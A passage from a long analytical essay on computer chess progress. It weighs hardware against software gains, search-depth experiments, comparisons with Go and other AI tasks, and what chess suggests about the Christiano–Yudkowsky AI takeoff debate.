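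Positions per second are a better unit, though still a poor one, because programs differ in how much work they do on each position. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million a second. The blog post *Chess* gives 4.45 million for a home PC with a two-core processor from about Rybka 3's time, running a benchmark based on the engine Fritz. If four cores doubled that speed, Deep Blue was still more than 20 times as fast. A PC program that weighed thousands of features in each position would examine far fewer positions per second than the benchmark did.

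The ratings are uncertain too. A rating of 2,700 for Deep Blue is close to Moravec's estimate, but Deep Blue performed at about 2,875 in the 1997 rematch. Using the higher rating would reduce Rybka 3's lead to about 330 points. Rybka 3 was very probably stronger on much less hardware, so the comparison supports Yudkowsky's general point, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much computing power the better software saved.

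Deep Blue's team relied on chess knowledge as well as speed, and IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve that knowledge after the machine's 1996 defeat. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) concludes from Deep Blue's history that processing power can't make up for a poor method of scoring positions.

### Software that fits bigger computers

The split between hardware and software also depends on the level of play at which one measures it. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano attributed progress in chess to three factors:

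1. Better software.
2. Bigger computers.
3. Software that is better adapted to bigger computers.

The third factor needs separating from the first because programmers write for the machines they have. A method that is useless at 1,000 positions a second may be excellent at 10 million. When a new engine plays an old one on a modern computer, it benefits both from better ideas and from having been written for that kind of machine. Christiano wanted to know how much better software gets when people put far more work into it, so he needed to measure the first factor alone.

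He proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one, such as the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer world championship and a recent version of Stockfish. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter measures how much computing power the old engine needs to catch up.

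Suppose the new engine can win the first match with 1 percent of the old hardware's computing power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern hardware's power in the second. Software then improved by a factor of 100 at the old level of play and by a factor of 10,000 at the new one. The extra factor of 100 at the new level comes from adaptation to bigger computers. Christiano noted that the first match may understate progress, since few people still try to write good engines for tiny computers.

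He offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and up to $10,000 for a clean and convincing one. He also said he would probably give hippke $1,000 for a 2020 experiment that had already covered half of it by running a modern engine with less computing power.

Christiano later used hippke's results to compare the 1995 Fritz with Stockfish 8. He estimated that about twenty years of better software would have let someone win the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power. Better hardware over the same period would have cut the cost of that computing power by far more than a factor of 1,000. Hardware therefore mattered more for reaching the 1995 level of play, but Christiano thought software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs basically can't reach modern strength however much computing power they get.

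His estimate and the later Stockfish test differ greatly in how fast software improved:

| Level of play | Programs compared | Computing power saved by software | Time for software to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 champion | Fritz and Stockfish 8, about 20 years apart | 50-fold | 3.5 years |
| Best engine of 2021 | Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, 8 years apart | 32-fold | 1.6 years |

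Measured in doublings, software accounted for at most 36 percent of the progress in the first row and about 63 percent in the second. Adaptation to bigger computers probably explains some of this difference. It can't be the only cause, because the rows cover different years and only Stockfish 13 has a neural network. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly to avoid the complication of a neural network.

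Even a complete set of ratings would not give a unique split between hardware and software. Suppose an old engine is rated 2400 on an old PC and 2800 on a new one, while a new engine is rated 2900 on the old PC and 3500 on the new one. Total progress is 1,100 points. If we upgrade the computer first, hardware adds 400 points, or 36 percent of the total. If we upgrade the engine first, hardware adds 600 points, or 55 percent. The extra 200 points appear only when the new engine runs on the new computer, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Yudkowsky made the same point about AI in general when he wrote that better algorithms raise the returns on hardware, and better hardware raises the returns on algorithms.

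The factor of 50 may be the most useful of these numbers for someone worried about one project getting far ahead of the others. Christiano said that a chess project in 1995 with twenty years of future software progress could have matched the leader while spending one-fiftieth as much on computing power. He added that the ratio would be much more extreme if the comparison were with Deep Blue.

### What "hardware-bound" can fairly mean

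In the 1990s, the best chess programs played worse than their computers allowed, so hardware wasn't the only limit on their strength. In 2021, hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 PC, about nine years before PCs reached that level with the engines of their own time. He calls this a hardware overhang, meaning that computers are already fast enough for a certain level of play but nobody has written the program yet. His 2020 estimate was that a 1994 PC would have been fast enough.

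His own measurements suggest it could have been even earlier. Stockfish 8 needs to examine about 83,000 positions a move to reach Kasparov's rating of 2851. At three minutes a move, that is fewer than 500 positions a second, and the home PC from 1989 managed about 1,000. Even if the rating scale is 150 points too generous, that machine would have been roughly fast enough. This is only a calculation, since Stockfish 8 would have to be rewritten for such an old processor and might not have enough memory. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, more than 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs.

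Hardware limited earlier programs more tightly. Stockfish 8 is rated only about 1900 when it searches 4,300 positions a move, or 24 a second at tournament pace. On a slow enough computer, even a program with decades of later ideas would lose to a good club player.

After Deep Blue, engines became much stronger without needing more and more expensive computers. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a shift from special chess hardware to better software. Faster ordinary processors still helped, but developers no longer needed a supercomputer to set a new record.

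More computing power also helps only if the program can use it. According to *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a LessWrong essay, some of the strongest Go programs of the 1990s and early 2000s gained nothing from faster processors, because they relied on hand-coded knowledge and could not use the extra computation. Go programs began to improve steadily with computing power only after programmers adopted a new search method in the later 2000s. Chess programs had a search method that improved with computing power from the start, so their history makes faster hardware look more effective on its own than it is.

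Still, faster computers may have been needed to find the better programs. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on a PC from 1989. Christiano wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables from his experiment because developers had produced some of them with large computers, and counting that knowledge as pure software would exaggerate what human research achieved.

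Chess can therefore be called hardware-bound, in that a given program needed several times more computing power for each substantial gain, and programmers probably needed fast machines to develop better programs. But their programs were far from the best that their computers could have run. None of these studies measured how many of the later improvements much better programmers could have worked out by thinking and how many required millions of test games, so we don't know how quickly such programmers could have closed that gap.

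## Is chess unusual because search turns computing power into strength?

Chess is unusual in how simply computing power turns into playing strength, but several other tasks also improve by roughly equal amounts each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. A chess program uses a faster computer to search more moves ahead. The number of legal moves determines how much deeper it can search, and researchers have measured how much strength the extra depth adds by playing programs against copies of themselves that search less deeply.

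### The price of looking one step further

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A program that examined every line would need about 35 times as much computing power to look one ply (one player's move) further ahead. Good programs need much less because they use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move.

Suppose a program has already found that a quiet rook move keeps material level. It then considers taking a pawn with its queen and checks the opponent's replies one at a time. The first reply captures the queen and leaves the program eight points down. Taking the pawn is therefore worse than the rook move, so if the opponent has 35 replies, the program can skip the other 34, even though some may be even better for the opponent.

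The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves, and is largest when it always tries the best move first. In that ideal case, the number of final positions it must score is 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1, where d is an even number of steps:

| Steps | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
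| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 3.0 million |

With ideal pruning, two extra steps multiply the work by about 35, so one extra step multiplies it by the square root of 35, or about six. Doubling computing power then adds log 2 / log 6, or about 0.39 of a step.

Real programs don't order their moves perfectly, but they come close. *a short history of computer chess* gives a fivefold increase in work for each extra step. It also describes Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and a colleague built at Bell Laboratories from about $20,000 worth of chips. Belle examined about 180,000 positions a second, while supercomputers of the time managed 5,000. At three minutes a move, Belle could examine 32 million positions and a supercomputer 900,000. With ideal pruning, seven steps take 1.5 million positions, eight take 3 million and nine take 54 million, so Belle should have searched between eight and nine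 steps and the supercomputers just under seven. The reported depths are eight to nine for Belle and seven for the supercomputers.

Belle's success helped settle an argument about how to write chess programs. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* contrasts programs that tried to recognize patterns and form strategies as people do with programs that examined as many positions as possible. Belle took the second approach. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine to Become a Chess Master*, Belle searched four steps deep at first and eight by 1978, when it won its first computer championship.

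### The Belle experiments

*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reviews Ken Thompson's matches between versions of Belle, which are the source of the rule of 200 points per step. In the experiment published in 1982, versions searching from three to eight steps each played 20 games against the version one step deeper. The deeper version gained 246 rating points per step on average, with no sign that the gain shrank as depth increased. A year later, Thompson and Joe Condon published a larger experiment, in which every version from four to nine steps played every other. The average gain was 217 points per step, with a slight hint of a decline from six steps onward.

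Other programmers repeated the experiment with their own programs and got similar averages:

| Program | Published | Games per match | Points per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 20 | 246 |
| Belle | 1983 | 20 | 217 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 16 | 195 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 16 | 232 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 20 | 228 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 80 | 200 |

Lotech, a version of Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed, gained more than Hitech from each extra step of search. That would make sense if searching further partly replaces knowledge, but 16 games per match are far too few to establish it.

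The matches in all these experiments were too short to give precise results. A lead of 246 points corresponds to a score of about 16 out of 20. By Heinz's formula for the margin of error, a program with that score could have a true expected score anywhere from 62 to 98 percent, which is a lead of 90 to 640 points. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the formula is unreliable when one side scores so few points. The averages are more reliable than the individual match results, but the individual results are needed to tell whether the fifth extra step is worth less than the first. Heinz calculated that this would take at least 1,000 games per match.

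Heinz then ran an experiment of that size with Fritz 6, one of the strongest programs on sale. Seven matches covered depths from 5 to 12 steps, with between 1,050 and 3,000 games each. He found with 95 percent confidence that the gain from an extra step shrank as depth increased. Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found the evidence somewhat stronger than Heinz had claimed.

At greater depths the deeper version won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses hardly changed. This suggests that the gain shrinks because the shallower version makes fewer mistakes that a single extra step could expose. Extra depth still changed which moves programs chose, however. In tests on fixed sets of positions, which Heinz also describes, the program Crafty switched to a new best move about 15 to 17 percent of the time with each step from 9 to 14, and Heinz's own program did so about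 15 percent of the time at up to 16 steps. If Fritz behaved similarly, the later switches must have mattered less to the result of the game.

### How exponential hardware produces a straight line

The cost of depth and the value of depth together explain why a chart of chess ratings can be straight while a chart of computer speed curves steeply upward. If hardware doubles in speed every T years and each extra step adds a fixed number of points, then:

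points per year = points per step × 0.39 / T

If each extra step of search depth adds 200 points, each doubling of speed adds 0.39 steps, and speed doubles every two years, the rating rises by 200 × 0.39 / 2, or 39 points a year. The same program on ever faster computers would search one step deeper about every five years. The rating rises by the same amount each year because computer speed grows exponentially with time and the computation needed grows exponentially with depth.

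The formula assumes that each step is worth the same, and the Fritz experiment shows that this is not quite true. Better programs made up for the decline in the value of each step.

The description of chess gains as linear also depends on the Elo scale. Thompson and colleagues emphasize that chess needs exponentially more computing power for linear gains, unlike the power laws economists usually assume, in which multiplying an input by some factor multiplies the output by another. They estimate that ten times the computing power goes with 242 more Elo points. But 242 points make a player's odds about four times as good, so the same relationship is a power law on Felten's exponential version of the scale.

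### Go, weather and proteins

Chess programs could use this method because chess has a fairly small number of moves and positions that are easy to score. Go has many more moves, and its positions are hard to score. Thompson and colleagues point out that after each player has moved once, a chess game can have reached 400 positions and a Go game about 130,000. For Go, that is about 361 choices per move, one for each point on the empty board. With ideal pruning, each extra step would multiply the work by 19, compared with six in chess, and doubling the computing power would let a program search 0.24 of a step further.

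The larger number of moves explains only part of Go's difficulty. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo's hardware in 2016 had 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. An increase of that size would let a chess program search five steps deeper and a Go program three. Three more steps would still be useful if the program could judge the positions it reached, but they help little when its scores are nearly worthless. Counting the pieces gives a rough but usable score in chess but not in Go, where all stones are alike and a group's survival can depend on fights dozens of moves later.

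Many people concluded that Go would take far longer than chess. In 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later.

Go programmers found a way around the scoring problem in 2006. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program starts from a position and plays many games to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and uses the share of wins as the position's score. More computing power allows more trial games, which improves the estimate.

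In Thompson and colleagues' data since 1990, ten times the computing power goes with 246 more rating points in Go, almost exactly as many as in chess. But computing power explains only 49 percent of the variation in strength among Go programs, compared with 88 percent among chess programs. A typical Go program lies within about 400 points of the fitted line, and a typical chess program within about 180. So a program's method mattered much more in Go, and its hardware alone was a poor predictor of its strength.

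The same data suggest that Go programs improved faster because their computing power grew faster. It doubled every year, while that of chess programs grew by 38 percent a year. At the measured rates at which strength rose with computing power, this growth corresponds to gains of 74 points a year in Go and 34 in chess, compared with actual averages of 84 and 38. As with chess, the estimates from the fitted line include some gains that came from programmers' work, so they are more useful for comparing the two games than for separating the effects of hardware and programming.

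Weather forecasting shows a similar pattern without any game tree. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation. Thompson and colleagues find that the error in temperature forecasts falls by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in computing power. The error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Computing power explains between 73 and 94 percent of the variation in error, depending on how far ahead the forecast is.

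The evidence from protein folding and oil exploration is weaker. The researchers searched about 200 papers on predicting how proteins fold, but could establish the computing power of only five models. They planned to study four oil exploration companies but kept only one, because two had too little data and they distrusted the third's. Still, chess, Go and weather forecasting use quite different methods, and each improved by a roughly constant amount whenever computing power was multiplied by the same factor, so that relationship alone does not make chess unusual.

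### How long other tasks took

AI Impacts has estimated for several other tasks how long machines took to cross the human range. The last column adds the years that machines spent below the level of a human beginner:

| Task | Human range crossed | Years to cross it | Years since first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957–2006 | 49 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956–1994 | about 38 | 43 |
| Go | before 1987–2017 | more than 30 | 49 |
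| StarCraft | 1998–2018 | about 21 | about 21 |
| Image classification | 2012–2015 | 3 | more than 17 |

The start dates in Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, are mostly uncertain because they rely on informed guesses about early programs, which rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. The end date is better supported. A version of AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was beating that one in 89 games out of 100. Even if the May version's true chance of winning a game against Ke Jie had been only 12 percent, the October version would have been a better player than he was.

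In draughts, or checkers, the crossing of the human range began with a program by Arthur Samuel that appeared on television in 1956. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats the evidence that this program played at beginner level as weak, and allows for a crossing time as short as 33 years. The end date is also debatable, because the program Chinook became world champion in 1994 without beating the reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, in their match. Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer, after six games that were all drawn.

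StarCraft is a video game in which players command armies in real time without seeing everything the opponent does. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dates beginner-level programs to the game's release in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write them. Its end date is 2018, when DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's world championship circuit. That level is high but not superhuman, so crossing the full human range took longer. People also disagree about how fast AlphaStar should have been allowed to give commands.

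Image classification is the obvious exception. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) sets the beginner level at 81 percent, the median score of five people who tried the task. It sets the top of the human range at 94.9 percent, the score of one person who had studied the categories and practiced on a few hundred images. AlexNet, a neural network, passed the beginner level in 2012, and another network passed the top of the range in 2015.

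Nobody competes at ImageNet the way people compete at chess, so this human range is probably very narrow. A rough comparison treats each image as an opponent and applies the Elo formula to the share of images that a person or program classifies correctly. The gap between 81 and 94.9 percent is then about 256 points, an eighth of the distance from a chess beginner to Carlsen's record. The best programs went from 71.8 percent in 2010 to 95.5 percent in 2015, a gain of about 370 points, or 74 a year. Chess programs gained an average of 43 points a year while crossing the human range. By this measure, image classifiers improved less than twice as fast as chess programs, although they crossed the human range in a sixteenth of the time.

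The conversion probably understates their progress, because images vary widely in difficulty and the last few percent are the hardest. But it shows that a crossing time alone can mislead. The three years also leave out at least 14 years in which image classifiers were worse than an untrained person. Chess programs spent almost no time at that stage, since even a crude program that follows the rules and counts pieces plays about as well as a beginner.

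### Was chess chosen because its progress was slow?

In 2021, a commenter on Christiano's post *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that choosing chess for its long, clean record may mislead forecasters. A field has an unusually long history of progress only if machines were unusually slow to master it. Choosing a field for its consistency also rules out any field that had one huge breakthrough.

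The commenter saw chess as a case of slow accumulation. Programmers found faster ways to store positions, better scoring rules, and tables of openings and endings, but had no fundamental insight. In other fields, the commenter wrote, a single paper may make an impossible task easy, while progress on some old problems has come only from faster computers. Future AI could resemble any of these cases. Anyone who wants to learn about it from chess first has to explain why it should resemble chess, and the fact that chess progress is easy to measure doesn't explain that.

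Christiano agreed that board games had an obvious simple thing to try, so progress on them started early. But he answered that machine learning is also "a slow accumulation of little tricks", which makes the comparison with chess fair. He knew of very few cases in which a single breakthrough transformed a problem that people already cared about, and he asked for examples. He thought AI that helps with research would be more like chess or image classification than like multiplying numbers, where there is little left to discover.

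He also did not intend to rely on chess alone, and was willing to offer similar prizes for studies of algorithms that factor numbers or check whether they are prime. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If such returns turned out to be rare, he would be more skeptical of them elsewhere. He argued that someone who learns the facts about many fields will usually predict a new one better than someone who dismisses each as unrepresentative.

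The objection is right about the length of the climb. The five crossing times in the table average about 28 years. Requiring records of at least 20 years would exclude image classification and raise the average to almost 35 years without any change in AI. Four of the five tasks are also games, so even the full list is a poor sample of what people want AI to do.

Selection can also hide jumps. A search through long records will tend to miss breakthroughs that come early in a field's history, before there is a long trend to break. In 2012, AlexNet mislabeled 16.4 percent of the contest's images, while every other team that year and every team in 2010 and 2011 mislabeled at least 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* does not count this as a ten-year jump, but it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. AlexNet also partly answers Christiano's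 request for examples, since people certainly cared about image recognition in 2012.

On the other hand, Turing and Shannon took up chess around 1950, before they could know how slow progress would be, so it was not originally chosen for its slowness. Other researchers began work on draughts and Go over the next two decades. In all three games, programs took at least 30 years to cross the range of human skill. The games are therefore decent evidence about tasks that researchers attacked while computers were still extremely slow. Chess took decades partly because researchers had to wait for more computing power, and those who take up a task today start with far more of it.

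### Which features modern AI shares with chess

The most important feature of the chess record, the steady gain in strength from each multiplication of computing power, also appears in engines that use neural networks. In the comments on Christiano's post, hippke reported that Leela, a chess engine built around a neural network, follows nearly the same straight line as traditional engines on a plot of rating against the logarithm of computing power. Leela does slightly better than they do on fast computers and worse on slow ones. This makes it hard to argue that chess ratings rose steadily only because of traditional tree search.

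Search was so effective in chess partly because a program can work out exactly what position each move leads to, with very little computation, and the rules determine who won at the end of the game. Most tasks lack these features. Someone deciding which experiment to run or which company to buy cannot try every option and undo it. An AI working on such problems has to predict the results of its actions, and its errors add up as it looks further ahead. Programming and formal mathematics are closer to chess because a computer can run the code or check the proof, so extra search may well help more in those fields than elsewhere.

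Modern AI also does much of its computing before anyone uses the system, because developers use enormous amounts of computing power to train neural networks. A traditional chess engine did nearly all its calculation during the game, so its strength depended on the computer it ran on. Another commenter on the same post gave the example of KataGo, a free Go program. KataGo gains enough skill in training to reach the level of a strong amateur, 5 dan on a popular Go server, even when it runs on a single processor core and examines just one line of play per move. Older programs could not reach that level on large clusters of computers.

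The commenter concluded that comparing old and new engines on equal hardware leaves out most of what matters, because nobody could have trained such a network on 1990s computers. Christiano replied that neural network improvements may still follow the same pattern as other software improvements, and that he had seen no evidence that they don't.

Other AI systems could follow the same pattern as chess programs but improve faster. A developer who can pay for ten times as much training doesn't have to wait for processors to become ten times as fast. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the computing power used for protein-folding models grew about fourfold a year, compared with 38 percent a year for chess programs. At 242 points per tenfold increase, a chess program whose computing power quadrupled every year would have improved by about 146 points a year and gone from beginner to Carlsen's record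 in 14 years.

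## Did a small and steady research effort make the climb look smooth?

Steady effort may explain part of the smoothness, but nobody has good figures for how much work went into chess programs. The difficulty comes from a simple identity:

progress per year = effort per year × gain per unit of effort

Suppose ten programmers raise the top rating by 50 points a year, or five points each. If the number of programmers and the gain per programmer stay the same, the graph is a straight line. It is also straight if the field slowly grows to 40 programmers while the gain per programmer falls in proportion, to 1.25 points. Someone who sees only the ratings can't tell these two histories apart, but they lead to different forecasts. If the number of programmers then stays fixed, progress continues at 50 points a year in the first case but slows in the second, because the gain per programmer keeps falling.

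Even the multiplication is too generous, because people working on the same problem at the same time often duplicate each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, calls this the "stepping on toes" effect.

### How many people built the engines?

The most famous chess machines came from very small teams. IBM hired Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell in 1989 to continue their student work on Deep Thought, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. The Computer History Museum's *The core Deep Blue team* names only one other core member, Joe Hoane, who developed the software for searching on many processors at once. Horgan's 1996 interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, adds another programmer, a manager and a public relations manager. If four engineers and a manager all worked full time from 1989 to 1997,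 they spent about 40 person-years. That estimate leaves out any other IBM staff who helped make the chips and the supercomputer, and IBM's account gives no budget.

Commercial programs usually had one author, or at most two. Frans Morsch, Ed Schröder and Johan de Koning won 13 of the 15 Dutch open computer championships from 1985 to 1999, and a co-author is listed for only one of those wins. Morsch also wrote Fritz, and Vasik Rajlich wrote Rybka.

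The number of programs entering the world championships gives a rough idea of the size of the field:

| Year | Championship for all computers | Championship for microcomputers |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 13 | not yet held |
| 1983 | 22 | 15 |
| 1989 | 24 | 9 |
| 1995 | 24 | 33 |
| 1999 | 30 | held jointly |
| 2008 | 10 | no longer held |
| 2017 | 4 | no longer held |

Entries to the main championship a little more than doubled in 25 years, which suggests slow growth. The later decline in entries is weak evidence about effort. Teams had to travel to the event and move the pieces on a real board, and the rules on originality were strict, so many teams with strong programs stayed away. By then, anyone with a good PC could run a tournament at home.

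Stockfish began in 2008 as the work of three programmers. Since 2013, its developers have tested changes on computers lent by volunteers, and they normally accept a change only if it does well enough over tens of thousands of games. By 2026 this testing had used more than 20,000 years of processor time, the equivalent of 1,500 processors running continuously since 2013. The announcement of Stockfish 18 also credits people who contribute code, research and ideas, but doesn't include how many hours they work.

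No good data series exists for total research effort. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano offered between $100 and $1,000 for a plausible estimate of total investment in engine research over time. Any such estimate depends on whose work counts. Erdil and colleagues note that a case can be made for counting only people who work on the leading chess engines, or for counting everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing.

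Adding up different kinds of effort is also difficult. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recommends adding the growth rates of researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI that does research, each weighted by its share of spending. This could work for an AI company with accounts, but Stockfish's programmers mostly work for free on donated computers, so their spending shares would mean very little.

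### What happened when effort surged?

Without a full record of research effort over time, the best evidence comes from two occasions when effort clearly rose. If chess progress was smooth only because effort was steady, ratings should have climbed faster after each increase.

IBM's hiring of the Deep Thought team in 1989 is the earlier case. The best machines gained about 50 rating points a year from 1979 to 1990. From 1990 until the 1997 match, they gained about 47 a year, or about 60 after correcting for the difference between the American and international rating scales. Because the match had only six games, the yearly gain is uncertain by more than 40 points, so IBM could have nearly doubled the pace or not changed it at all.

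IBM's spending made its chess machines much faster. Deep Blue was about 200 times as fast as Deep Thought, while ordinary computers would have become roughly 11 times as fast in the same years if their speed doubled every two years. Campbell told AI Business in *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that the team doubled the size of the system between the two Kasparov matches. But earlier record holders had also used exceptional hardware, so IBM most likely kept an existing trend going for a few more years at much greater expense.

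The second case is Stockfish's public testing. Stockfish gained 120 points in the first 12 months of testing, about twice the usual pace, and reached the top of the main rating lists. Much of that gain was catching up with its rivals, though. The top rating on the Swedish list rose by only 20 points during 2013, then by about 48 points a year until 2019. That pace was much faster than in the five almost flat years before it, but no faster than the long-run average.

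Leaving out hardware changes the comparison a little. The association's newer test machine raised Stockfish 9's rating by 37 points. If the 2019 leader ran on that machine, about 250 of the 288 points gained since 2013 came from better programs, or 42 a year. Grace's rough split between hardware and software gives 28 a year from better programs before 2008. Better programs may therefore have been adding points about 50% faster than before, after a very large increase in testing and at a level of play where each point is probably harder to gain. That fits the history in which effort has to keep growing just to hold the pace, but choosing other years could give a different answer.

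Stockfish's releases show how the choice of axis can make progress look smooth. Stockfish 11 was 50 points stronger than version 10. Among later versions, Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 points, version 18 gained 46 (VandeVondele, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*), and version 19 gained 44. On a graph of strength against version number, this is almost perfectly steady, but the developers decide when to release each version. About 17 months passed between versions 17 and 18, and only seven between versions 18 and 19, so the pace in these tests rose from about 33 points a year to about 75.

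### Innovations and industries

Christiano and Yudkowsky traced part of their disagreement about takeoff to the difference between an innovation and an industry. A few people pursue an innovation, often with a new idea, as the Wright brothers did with aircraft. In an industry such as semiconductors, many people already spend a lot of money on a known goal. Christiano expects large jumps mainly in areas that few people have worked on. He also thinks innovations usually start out too crude to matter much and become more like industries as people improve them.

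One reason is the law of large numbers. Suppose a field gains 50 points in a typical year from two independent improvements averaging 25 points each, and the size of each improvement varies by about as much as its average. The yearly total will typically differ from 50 by about 35 points. If the gain comes instead from 100 such improvements averaging half a point each, the total will typically differ by only about five. The expected gain is the same in both cases, but the line is much straighter in the second.

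Christiano used this distinction to explain Go. He thought DeepMind could make so much progress because people had previously invested extremely little in Go programs. Within a few years, the work went from single programmers to a large team at a rich company. He would therefore measure progress in Go against research spending as well as time. He guessed that the result would look fairly ordinary, though he said he did not know the details.

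His argument for smooth AI progress requires both that gains come more easily in neglected areas and that nobody will be neglecting the relevant parts of AI when takeoff begins. In 2021 he put annual spending at around $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected the total to reach something like trillions. A newcomer would then have to compete with a huge amount of earlier work, which DeepMind didn't have to do in Go.

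Computer chess had few people working on it, like an innovation, but its progress was mostly smooth, like an industry's. One likely reason is that somebody was always trying the next obvious thing, so chess never suffered the neglect that Christiano saw in Go. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) suggests another reason, which is that chess programmers had a clear rule that an idea was good if it made a program play better. They could check this by playing games, so even a lone hobbyist could add something useful. Some of the smoothness also came from the chip industry, which supplied faster processors year after year whether or not anyone was improving the programs.

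The exceptions are at least as informative. Rybka 3's large jump in 2008 came from a very small project, as Christiano would expect. But Erdil and colleagues also find a clear jump in Stockfish's efficiency in 2020, when it adopted a neural network. By then a large community had been testing small changes for seven years. The idea came from people who wrote programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and a narrow count of chess programmers would exclude them. A busy, competitive field can therefore miss an important idea for years.

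### Does investment make progress smooth?

Yudkowsky doubted that foresight and investment smooth out change as reliably as Christiano assumed. During their conversation in September 2021, markets were falling over trouble at the Chinese property company Evergrande, which Yudkowsky had been reading about for several weeks. He also thought that investors had reacted late to Covid and to the collapse of the American mortgage market. Financial markets have far more participants than AI and are much easier to enter. Since even these markets can react late and swing wildly, he questioned why investors would make the impact of AI early and gradual.

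Christiano replied that the market had dropped 1.5 percent between Friday and Tuesday, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that a 2 percent fall was close to noise and that he had meant the larger swings in assets closer to Evergrande.

Markets are good evidence that well-funded people overlook things, but they are a poor model of how engines improve. A share price can fall by half in a minute because of one piece of news, whereas a chess program gets stronger only when someone writes and tests better code. Yudkowsky's AlphaGo example is more relevant. He argued that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. If a small missing piece can make that much difference, heavy spending on the other pieces doesn't guarantee gradual progress. Christiano can answer that Go lacked investment,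 but the chess program that adopted the shogi network did not lack it.

### Which way this cuts for AI

Chess is too slow a guide to the speed of AI progress because its research effort was small and grew slowly. Entries to the computer chess championship took about 20 years to double, while spending on AI has risen steeply. If each doubling of effort brought the same gain in both fields, a field whose effort doubled every year would improve 20 times as fast as one whose effort doubled every 20 years. The real ratio depends on how quickly returns fall in each field, which researchers have tried to estimate statistically with limited success. Still, only a small number of people worked on chess programs over those decades, and AI companies can put in the same amount of work far more quickly.

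The same confound can lead people to overestimate how fast AI will progress later. A trend measured while spending was growing will probably slow down if spending stops growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from a period when computing power was also growing rapidly, so they may credit better software with gains that needed more computing power. For example, the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, helps much more with large amounts of training compute than with small amounts.

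Chess gives Christiano some support on smoothness. If a few dozen programmers produced a fairly even record, thousands of researchers should produce a more even one, as long as many of them are working on the ideas that turn out to matter. A large field also has less room for the kind of surge that DeepMind brought to Go, because it can't easily multiply its budget by a thousand. But Christiano said takeoff could be faster if investment in self-improving AI went from a few individuals to $10 billion at a company like Google within a few years. AI systems that can do research could also increase effort very quickly without anyone hiring more people, and chess programmers never had such help while engines were climbing to the level of the world champion.

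## Did self-play systems cross the same range much faster?

Yes, if one counts only the time a program spends learning. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, began with random moves and needed four hours of chess against itself to become stronger than Stockfish. Earlier programs had taken 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best human player. But the four hours leave out the years of research behind AlphaZero's method, and they don't measure how far it moved the best rating ahead of its trend:

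| Measure | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's full training run | 9 hours | 13 days |
| Research behind it | 22 years since NeuroChess, an early learning program | 11 years since programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search |
| Lead over the earlier rating trend | 0 to 2 years | about 10 years |

The Go lead in the last row belongs to AlphaGo Zero, the program from which DeepMind developed AlphaZero.

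### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain that the network gives each move in a position a probability, as a first guess at how good the move is. It also gives the position a value, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

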